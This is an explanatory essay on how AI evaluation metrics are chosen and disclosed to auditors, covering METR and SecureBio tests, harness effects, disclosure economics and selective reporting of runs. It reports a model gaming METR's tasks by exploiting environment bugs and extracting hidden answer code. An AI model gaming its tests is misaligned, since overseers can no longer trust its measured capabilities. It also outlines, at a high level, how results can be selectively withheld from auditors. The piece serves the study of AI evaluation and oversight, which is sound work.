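# Who should decide which AI evaluation metrics developers disclose to auditors

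## What an auditor sees, and who decides it

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a computer network, as distinct from what it usually does. Companies that train advanced models run these tests before a release, and the results help them choose safeguards or decide whether to release the model at all. Outside organisations also test the models. The nonprofit METR measures how well models carry out long software tasks, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests for skills relevant to biological weapons. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds the internal measurements. The auditor is the outside party that judges the developer's claims, whether or not it runs its own tests. Many sources use "evaluator" or "assessor" instead of "auditor".

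An auditor works from metrics, which are measurements used to infer a model's capability or risk, together with the rules for scoring them. One capability can have many metrics, and they can disagree widely. Disclosure means giving a metric or result to the auditor, while publication means giving it to the public. A developer can do one without the other. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) noted that several developers share many details of their evaluations with particular outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standard governs how they work with developers or what their reports include. The two sides negotiate each time, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

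### One evaluation from start to report

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model, to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio tested it beforehand, and the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lets readers follow the choices made between asking whether the model could help someone misuse biology and publishing a number.

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help cause an epidemic, so someone has to choose what to measure instead. SecureBio used four question-and-answer benchmarks, three "agentic" benchmarks in which the model works through many steps with tools, and open-ended conversations with staff scientists. One of the question-and-answer benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

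The next choice is which version of the model to test. SecureBio had several checkpoints (versions saved during development). It reported on the one it understood to be the representative launch candidate, and on a "railfree" version of that checkpoint without the learned tendency to refuse. The difference mattered most on a task that asks for genetic sequences that can evade DNA suppliers' screening. The launch candidate refused outright, while the railfree version set a new high score using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient for a real attacker. An auditor with access only to the launch candidate would have seen the refusal but not learned how well the model could do the task.

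Results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester spends on getting a model's best performance. OpenAI's content filters were off during the test, and OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. The headline results came from runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness (the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries). The token budget, the amount of text a model may process, matters as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so even the best score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

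Scoring also involves choices. When SecureBio assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it had to decide how to score refusals. It reported some results twice, once counting refusals as zeros and once excluding the refused runs. Excluding refusals can mean ranking a model on very little data. Anthropic's Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 this way on a test about dangerous pathogens, after refusing more than 90% of it. On one protein-design task, every GPT-5.5 run contained a refusal, so excluding refused runs left no data, although the model often went on to supply part of the answer.

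Someone also has to decide which runs to keep. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs on each question benchmark. A tester who kept only the best or worst run would get a different number from the same data.

The remaining choices are what to give the auditor and what to publish. SecureBio produced its own scores, so it mainly needed the model versions and advice on elicitation from OpenAI. It then published a short summary and a longer technical report. Evaluation reports seldom give readers enough detail to retrace the steps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were selected and paid. The details most often missing were the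 ones a reader needs to judge whether someone had steered the result. These scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and they predate the 2026 reports.

### Two findings that turned on the metric

METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main metric is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

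The model cheated on the tasks at a higher rate than any public model that METR (2026) had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far past the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.

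On the lowest figure, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer observed. On the highest, it can do work that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. The same issue had arisen with GPT-5.4, whose horizon, according to OpenAI, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from exploits. Neither counting such successes nor removing them is simply correct. Finding a hole in a test environment is a skill, and in some threat scenarios an alarming one, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could finish a long engineering project.

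METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. Because METR could no longer rely on its own metric, it based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

The second case concerns the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out unaided. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two top scores for OpenAI's next flagship: 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness offers every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests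 and condenses long histories (compaction). The two top scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that explains almost none of the gap, since the scores at maximum effort are 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a score of 99.9% in its opening lines. The figure then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made that comparison without a caveat. When both models used the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, a large jump but much smaller than the one first reported.

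OpenAI had a serious argument for its settings. Its researchers explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the generic harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When the harness retained reasoning and used compaction, as OpenAI's own products do, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses under separate labels, because the generic one compares models under equal conditions and the other measures a model with the features its developer built for it.

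A high score on a puzzle benchmark benefits the developer, so OpenAI had good reason to look for those two settings and advertise them. But a high score on a dangerous-capability test can bring restrictions or delay, so a developer that knew of two such settings would gain by not mentioning them. In its playbook, OpenAI does call avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and promises evaluators specific guidance on drawing out maximum performance, but an auditor can't easily check that the guidance is complete.

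### Four powers

An auditor's "access" or "independence" consists of at least four things: the power to decide what is measured, what the developer discloses to the auditor, what the auditor may test for itself, and what reaches the public. People often speak of these as if they were one.

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR chose the tasks and the scoring, while OpenAI decided which internal benchmark scores and incident reports to share. OpenAI also set the terms of testing, which covered the final model, a railfree version and the model's raw reasoning, all over a remote connection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that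 readers should not take the evaluation for robust formal oversight.

Each power could sit with the developer, the auditor, a regulator or a standards body.

| Power | Developer | Auditor | Regulator | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Writes its own thresholds and picks the tests | Brings its own tests | Names metrics in a rule | Publishes common test methods |
| What the auditor is told | Selects results and documents | Requests a list, by contract | Compels disclosure | Sets a minimum list |
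| What the auditor may test | Grants model versions and days | Declines work if access is too thin | Orders access | Defines sufficient access |
| What the public learns | Reviews or redacts reports | Publishes its own report | Requires or restricts publication | Prescribes a report format |

Most of the first column describes practice in 2026. OpenAI, for instance, defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI also chose the mix of benchmarks and expert judgement for deciding whether GPT-6 Astra met that definition.

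Public bodies have begun to work on the first power but have not yet taken it over. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance on third-party evaluation in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). In the United States, NIST, the federal standards institute, plans to write the first draft of a testing standard and pass it through a private-sector committee to the international standards organisations. NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than anyone else.

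### Degrees of access and information

The two middle powers vary in degree. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What it learns about the developer's own evaluations |
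|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with filters off, refusals removed or reasoning visible | Bare assertions, for example that internal results do not conflict with the auditor's |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activity, and retrain the model on chosen data | Methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals |
| AL3, "white-box" | View and alter the model's internal states, retrain it towards any objective, inspect its safety filters | Full reports, thresholds and transcripts |

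On this scale, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, though a generous form of it. More of one kind of access does not make up for less of another. For example, a hidden backdoor is still very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an auditor who has the whole training dataset. The length of access also varies. Charnock and colleagues cite a norm of at least 20 business days from the European code, yet two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days, cut the scope of its work to fit, and ended up with four, as NPR found in its disclosure.

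### Why the developer knows more, and why it holds back

A developer watches its model through months of training, knows what went into the data, tests the model with many harnesses, and hears about incidents when its own staff use it. An auditor can't learn all of this from a week of queries. Some of the developer's reasons for withholding part of this information are good.

Trade secrets are the most familiar reason to withhold information from auditors. Even the word probabilities in grey-box access can let an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. Security is another reason. A list of prompts that defeat a safety filter would help attackers if it leaked, and a model without refusals could be misused. Some results are hazardous in themselves. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, sorts information from biology evaluations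 into what the public may see, what should stay among trusted experts and what should stay private. Auditors also withhold information for this reason. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security firm Irregular, omits technical details of flaws that the model found, because some might still be present in deployed systems.

Other reasons for withholding results serve only the developer. A bad result can delay a launch, require expensive safeguards or embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" among the risks of wider access, alongside leaks and misuse. Such damage hurts the company, but the public gains nothing when the company avoids it.

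The two kinds of reason are hard to tell apart because developers state them in the same words. One assessor's agreement with OpenAI, one of four announced in November 2026, lets the company withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Any of these reasons may be true in a given case, but the assessor may be unable to tell whether it is.

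Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, study software that screens job applicants or borrowers. They apply an old problem from economics, in which one party (the principal, here the public) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. A developer that reports on its own model is in much the same position as the agent. They argue that a claim of secrecy should be open to rebuttal and that disclosure should vary with the audience, with error rates going to everyone, for instance, and code only to regulators. By the same reasoning, a trade secret in an evaluation is a strong reason not to publish it, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and reads the documents on the developer's premises. An auditor who works for several developers may still carry know-how from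 one to the next.

Whoever writes the rules cannot see which results a developer holds, or which of its reasons are sincere. Models of voluntary disclosure predict what the developer would reveal without any rule. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that lead a self-interested party to do what the rule-maker wants, even when the rule-maker lacks such information. For example, if one child cuts a cake and the other chooses the first slice, the cutter divides it evenly and no parent needs to measure. Disclosure rules are harder to get right because the developer adapts to them. Suppose a rule demands the highest score that the developer obtained in any harness. The developer can no longer report only the harness in which a dangerous model looks weak, but it now has a reason to try fewer harnesses.

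## Predicting what a developer will disclose unasked

A disclosure rule would be unnecessary if developers revealed everything voluntarily. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when a seller with private information about a product will do so. If buyers take silence as an admission of bad news, the seller gains nothing by staying silent. Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom and John Roberts extended it in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

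### How silence unravels

Suppose five developers run the same safety test, on which a higher score means a safer model, and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. The auditor knows the five scores but not who got which. If no one discloses, the auditor's best guess for each developer is the average, 50. That guess is too low for the developer that scored 90, so it discloses its score. The other four average 40, so the auditor's guess for each of them falls to 40, and the developers that scored 70 and 50 both gain by disclosing. The remaining two average 20, so the developer that scored 30 discloses too. Only the developer that scored 10 stays silent, and the auditor can infer its score.

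If this argument described AI developers, an auditor would need no legal powers and would only have to treat silence with suspicion. But the argument depends on several assumptions. The auditor must be able to verify a disclosed score, know that the developer has a result, and read silence sceptically. The developer must expect that reading, and disclosure itself must impose no burden. Everyone must also agree on which results are bad news. A high score on a hacking test attracts customers who want a security tool but alarms a regulator, so an auditor can't be sure whether silence means a high score or a low one.

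Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition between informed parties with opposed interests can partly make up for a reader's limited sophistication, because each party reveals what the other would rather hide. AI developers have rivals with a motive to expose a bad result. But when only one company has run a test, its rivals don't have the result, so competition does little to bring it out.

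### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a fixed cost of disclosing, such as the value of the information to competitors. In a simple version, the safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosing it harms the developer as much as losing *c* points of score. Suppose developers withhold every score below some cut-off *t*. The auditor then assumes that a silent developer has the average withheld score, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between disclosing, which yields *t* − *c*, and staying silent, which yields *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. Developers therefore withhold the bottom fifth of scores when *c* is 0.1, the bottom half when it is 0.25, and all scores when it is 0.5.

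In this model, disclosure harms every developer equally, but only those with low scores stay silent because of it. A developer with a real trade secret and an excellent score discloses anyway. So a claim of confidentiality is evidence of a poor result even when an auditor has confirmed that the claim is true.

The formula also suggests that confidentiality terms could increase disclosure without compulsion, because they lower its cost by limiting who else sees the information. If they cut the cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the cut-off falls from 0.4 to 0.1. They can't reduce the part of the cost that comes from the auditor's own reaction, for example when a bad score would delay a launch.

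### When the developer may have no result

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops a different assumption, that the reader knows the company has information to disclose. In his model, a company without any can't prove that it has none. Developers often have believable reasons for a missing result. GPT-5.5's refusals, for example, left SecureBio without usable data on one protein-design task. A developer's own tests can fail in the same way or not finish before a launch.

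Take the safety score between 0 and 1 again, with free disclosure, and let *q* be the probability that the developer holds a result. Call the auditor's reading of silence *s*. A developer with a score above *s* discloses it, and a developer with a score below *s* hides among those that have nothing to show. Silence therefore comes from two groups:

- Developers without a result, who make up 1 − *q* of the total. Their models would score 0.5 on average.
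- Developers with a result below *s*, who make up *qs* of the total. Their average score is *s*/2.

The auditor's reading has to match the average over both groups:

*s* = [(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qs* × *s*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qs*]

Multiplying out gives *qs*² + 2(1 − *q*)*s* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*s* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*

Developers withhold every score below *s*. The share of developers that disclose no score is √(1 − *q*), which makes the other columns of this table easy to calculate.

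| Probability that the developer has a result (*q*) | Cut-off below which it withholds (*s*) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |

At *q* = 0.75, a developer whose model scored 0.05 can stay silent, and the auditor will treat the model as if it had scored 0.33. At *q* = 0.96, the auditor treats silence as a score of about half that. The score falls only because the auditor is surer that a result exists; the models and the developers' honesty are the same in both rows.

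This suggests that a rule-maker can reduce withholding without demanding any scores, by making it known which tests a developer ran, for example through a public register. But strong suspicion isn't enough, because the cut-off falls slowly as *q* approaches 1. If an auditor is 99% sure that a test took place, the developer can still hide the bottom eleventh of scores. To lower the cut-off to 0.01, the auditor would have to be about 99.99% sure, which in practice requires a record of the test.

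Such a record would also help honest developers. A developer that really has no result has an average model, worth 0.5, but at *q* = 0.75 the auditor values the model at only a third, being unable to tell this developer from those hiding poor results. None of this helps with a metric the auditor has never heard of, because the auditor won't become suspicious when its result is missing.

### When readers are credulous

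Unraveling also stops if some readers don't draw the sceptical inference. Suppose a share *n* of readers infers nothing from silence and guesses 0.5, while the rest correctly infer that silent developers lie below the cut-off. If the developer cares about the average guess, the cut-off is *n*/(1 + *n*). If *n* is 0.5, developers withhold the bottom third of scores, as in Dye's example at *q* = 0.75, even though disclosure is free and everybody knows that a result exists.

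Laboratory experiments suggest that such readers are common. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders could stay silent but couldn't lie. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, so it made sense for senders to withhold bad news. An earlier version of the paper reported that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

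The receivers made their mistake when they had no repeated feedback. A professional auditor is probably more suspicious than a laboratory volunteer, though the experiments didn't test professionals. But an auditor seldom learns what a silent developer was hiding, and so gets little of the feedback that might correct the error. Readers of published results get still less, and even journalists who cover AI can miss what a headline score leaves out, as The Next Web did with GPT-6 Astra.

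A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, concluded that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A rule could do this more directly for auditors by requiring them to score a missing result as a bad one. Unraveling requires auditors to treat missing results this way, and with a rule, that wouldn't depend on each auditor's temperament.

### The mildest of ten runs

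So far we have assumed that the developer has one result and either discloses it or says nothing. In practice, it can run a test many times and disclose only one run. The auditor then receives a real score that would pass any check of its accuracy, and has no silence to be suspicious of.

Suppose a developer runs a dangerous-capability test ten times, and the random noise in each run is independent and follows the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The lowest, and so least alarming, of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations below the true mean. The lowest of two scores will average about 0.56 standard deviations below it, and the lowest of a hundred about 2.5.

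Reporting only the lowest of several scores can easily put a model below a threshold. Suppose a rule triggers extra safeguards at a score of 50%, the model's true average is 53%, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. One run has a 16% chance of scoring below 50%. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the lowest score averages about 48.4%. The developer can report that score without falsifying anything by leaving out the other nine runs, and it may sincerely believe that some of them had gone wrong.

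Assuming that the runs' errors are independent tends to overstate how much someone can gain by choosing among them. Runs of related models tend to fail on the same questions, and noise shared by all the runs gives no advantage to the person choosing. The average gap for the mildest of ten runs is 1.54 standard deviations if the errors are independent, 1.13 if the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.46, and 0.49 if the correlation is 0.90.

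### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where developers want high scores. Visitors type in a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that companies could test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, see the scores privately, and publish only the one they preferred. In contests collected from the live site between January and March 2025, it identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10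 from Google. Adding the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private models from academic laboratories.

To estimate the gain from this, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of variants grew. They give two inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also ran an experiment on the real leaderboard in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere,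 which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. LMArena argued that the simulated gain reflected a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of votes, compared with about 64% for a 100-point lead. LMArena added that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. It also denied favouring large companies, saying its published policy let any provider test as many variants as the system could handle.

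LMArena is right that the simulation can't settle the size of the effect, because the result depends on the assumed spread. It is also right that the margins overlap, but that doesn't help its case much, since no one claimed that one of the identical copies was better. The 17-point gap between them was noise, and a company that may publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

The most persuasive point in the reply is that a lucky score won't last if the public keeps testing the model after release. LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough new votes had come in. Its *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 applies a similar label, "preliminary", to any model that the site tested anonymously before release. The policy still allows multiple private variants and shares their results only with the provider.

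Fresh votes work fairly well as a remedy for the Arena, but a dangerous-capability test before a launch usually has no equivalent. The developer reports a score and launches the model, and few people have a reason or the access to repeat the test on the same version. Singh and colleagues proposed a remedy that does carry over, in which nobody may retract a score after submission and every variant's result becomes public. For an auditor, a confidential list of all the variants and runs would serve the same purpose.

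LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, thought this missed the point, because the unpublished scores of withdrawn variants would help people judge how good a company is at building useful models.

LMArena also defended private testing as a way for developers to find their best model, and choosing between variants that really differ is a normal part of development. But if a developer runs a danger test on twenty checkpoints and releases the one that scores as least dangerous, an auditor can't easily tell whether that checkpoint is safer or got its score by chance.

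### How many hidden tries a claim can survive

An outsider who sees one score can't correct for the hidden ones without knowing how many variants were tested and how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before its published lead over a rival model stops being good evidence that any of its variants is better. The result is a curve because the number depends on how similar the variants are. In one example, the lead remains good evidence with as many as 17 hidden variants, provided that the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56. The same lead would not be good evidence with 27 variants, the number Meta tested.

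Similarity between variants helps the developer's claim considerably. In Yang and Chen's example scenarios, the best of 27 related variants needs the same margin of victory as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. But outsiders can't observe the similarity, and it's easy to measure wrongly. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 when the researchers pooled all the questions and 0.46 when they used the combined score that determines the ranking. A small mathematics benchmark supplied 8.6% of the questions but about 91% of the random variation in that score. When the researchers treated the larger benchmark's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92.

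On another leaderboard, Yang and Chen then checked 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if nobody had tested anything in private. Hidden selection can only matter for the other three, whose leads were convincing to begin with. An auditor should therefore ask for error margins before worrying about hidden runs. For claims with convincing leads, the auditor then needs the number of variants and the losing scores, which only the developer has.

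### What developers volunteer in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public, with a point for each adequate disclosure. The average was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new, 36 had changed and only 9 stayed the same. Participation is a clearer sign that companies have become less willing to disclose. In 2024, 14 companies prepared reports for the index, and in 2025 only 7 did, although the researchers approached more companies. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

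The index measures publication, so it can't show what companies tell auditors in confidence. It is still a fair test of unraveling in one respect, because companies know the indicators and the researchers give no points for silence, which is the sceptical reading the theory requires. The researchers also solved part of Dye's problem by letting a company that lacks some piece of information earn the point if it says so and names the supplier that has it.

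Disclosure did not unravel, meaning that the best performer's disclosure did not put pressure on the next best, and so on down the line, as the theory predicts. Scores in the index ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records a fall for Meta from 60 to 31. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. IBM's 95 seems to have put no pressure on OpenAI or Google to disclose more, perhaps because few of their customers choose a model by how much its maker discloses.

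Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, partly because competitors could use that information. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, OpenAI earned one point across the 29 indicators for those subjects, for describing its web crawler and how website owners can block it. Most of the other entries read "Not disclosed".

Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but leave out much of what a reader would need to check them. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that a model scored well only because it had seen the answers in training.

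*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer and much larger count, covering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checks whether the basic settings needed to repeat each test were reported. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Maximum output length was missing for 95.6%, and temperature, which controls how random the output is, for 93.9%. The paper also compares 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. The outside parties had reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers 0.0%.

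Some of these gaps may come from how the data were collected. Reuel and colleagues gathered many results automatically from leaderboards and testing software, and a setting in a developer's footnote may not have reached the database. The zero in particular deserves some caution. Even so, effort and secrecy are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because a temperature setting takes a few characters to write and reveals no trade secret. More likely, developers omit settings because hardly any readers mark a result down when they are missing.

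Missing settings also undermine the first assumption of unraveling, that the auditor can verify what the developer discloses, because a score is hard to check without its settings. Independent results could serve as a check, but Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Developer-only reports were much more common for tests of agents (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%), so independent checks are most lacking for long, tool-using tasks, where the harness and token budget can greatly change a score.

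The transparency index also shows that companies disclose more when asked. In 2024 the researchers requested a report on each indicator, and companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 they sent all 13 companies their provisional scores, including the six that had submitted nothing. The replies clarified, corrected or added to 18.9 disclosures per company, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, though a small part of the rise came from the researchers making their own scoring more consistent. Companies that are willing to answer are probably more open to start with, so a reluctant developer might disclose less. But much of the missing information was evidently easy to disclose, and companies had little reason to withhold it once someone asked for a specific item. The researchers could ask for specific items only because they already had a list of 100 indicators.

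## Drawing out metrics the auditor does not know exist

A list like the transparency index's 100 indicators can't include a metric the auditor doesn't know exists. Before OpenAI publicised its two settings for ARC-AGI-3, a tester who had never heard of compaction had no reason to ask for a score with it switched on, and a report without that score wouldn't have looked incomplete.

### Why suspicion doesn't help

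Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, illustrate the problem with restaurant hygiene grades, which run from A to F. A diner who knows about the grades takes a window with no grade as a bad sign, but one who has never heard of them can conclude nothing from it. According to Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proved in 2021 that, more generally, unraveling breaks down when the reader may be unaware of something the other side could have disclosed.

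In the earlier example with safety scores between 0 and 1, an auditor who doesn't know about the test would value a silent developer's model at 0.5, the average, so the developer could hide a bad result without penalty.

Unawareness can also keep fairly good results hidden. A restaurant with a B may be better than most, but a diner who has never seen the grades before might assume they mean pass or fail and read the B as a fail. Halpern and Piermont show that a restaurant that expects this may prefer not to post its grade. A developer with a middling score on an unfamiliar test, such as one for sabotage skills, has the same worry, because the auditor has no other models' scores to compare it with.

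### When an agent volunteers a metric

If an auditor's suspicion can't make a developer disclose a metric the auditor doesn't know exists, the auditor depends on the developer having its own reasons to disclose it. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, worked out when such reasons exist. Their model has a principal, who wants a task done, and an agent, who can do it. The task is worth *b* to the principal and costs the agent *C*, which varies from task to task. The principal knows how costs are distributed but never sees the cost of a particular task. The agent also knows of a metric that is correlated with the cost and that the principal doesn't know exists.

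The game has four steps:

1. The agent decides whether to tell the principal about the metric. At this point it doesn't yet know the cost of the coming task or what the metric will read.
2. The principal sets a price. If it knows about the metric, it can set a different price for each reading.
3. The agent learns the cost, and the principal sees the metric's reading if it knows to look.
4. The agent does the task if the price covers the cost, and otherwise declines.

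The principal can check every reading, so an agent that has revealed a metric can't lie about it or hide the readings it dislikes. Wang and colleagues have in mind online platforms and regulators that can collect almost any data but don't know which data matter.

If the agent conceals the metric, the principal offers one price *p* for every task. The agent accepts when its cost *C* is below *p*, which happens with probability *F*(*p*), and the principal then keeps *b* − *p*. The principal therefore picks the price that maximises *F*(*p*)(*b* − *p*). The agent earns *p* − *C* on each task it accepts. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the agent earns it only while the principal can't tell cheap tasks from expensive ones. If the agent reveals the metric, the principal solves the same problem separately for each reading.

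The principal never loses by learning about a metric, since it could always ignore the readings and offer the old price. The agent will earn less on tasks that the metric shows to be cheap, but it can now get a price that covers expensive tasks it would have turned down. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a university might gladly tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols, which suggests high costs, but keep quiet about the private donations it expects.

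Two theorems make this precise for a metric that reports only whether a task's cost is above or below a cut-off. Theorem 1 covers high cut-offs, where the metric singles out the most expensive tasks. If the task is worth somewhat more to the principal than the highest possible cost, the agent prefers to reveal every metric whose cut-off is high enough. If the task were worth far more than that, the principal would already be paying enough to cover the most expensive tasks, and the metric could only reduce the agent's pay. If it were worth too little, the principal wouldn't pay for the expensive tasks even after learning which they were.

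Theorem 2 covers low cut-offs, where the metric singles out the cheapest tasks. When the cut-off is just above zero, the agent loses by revealing the metric, so it conceals it.

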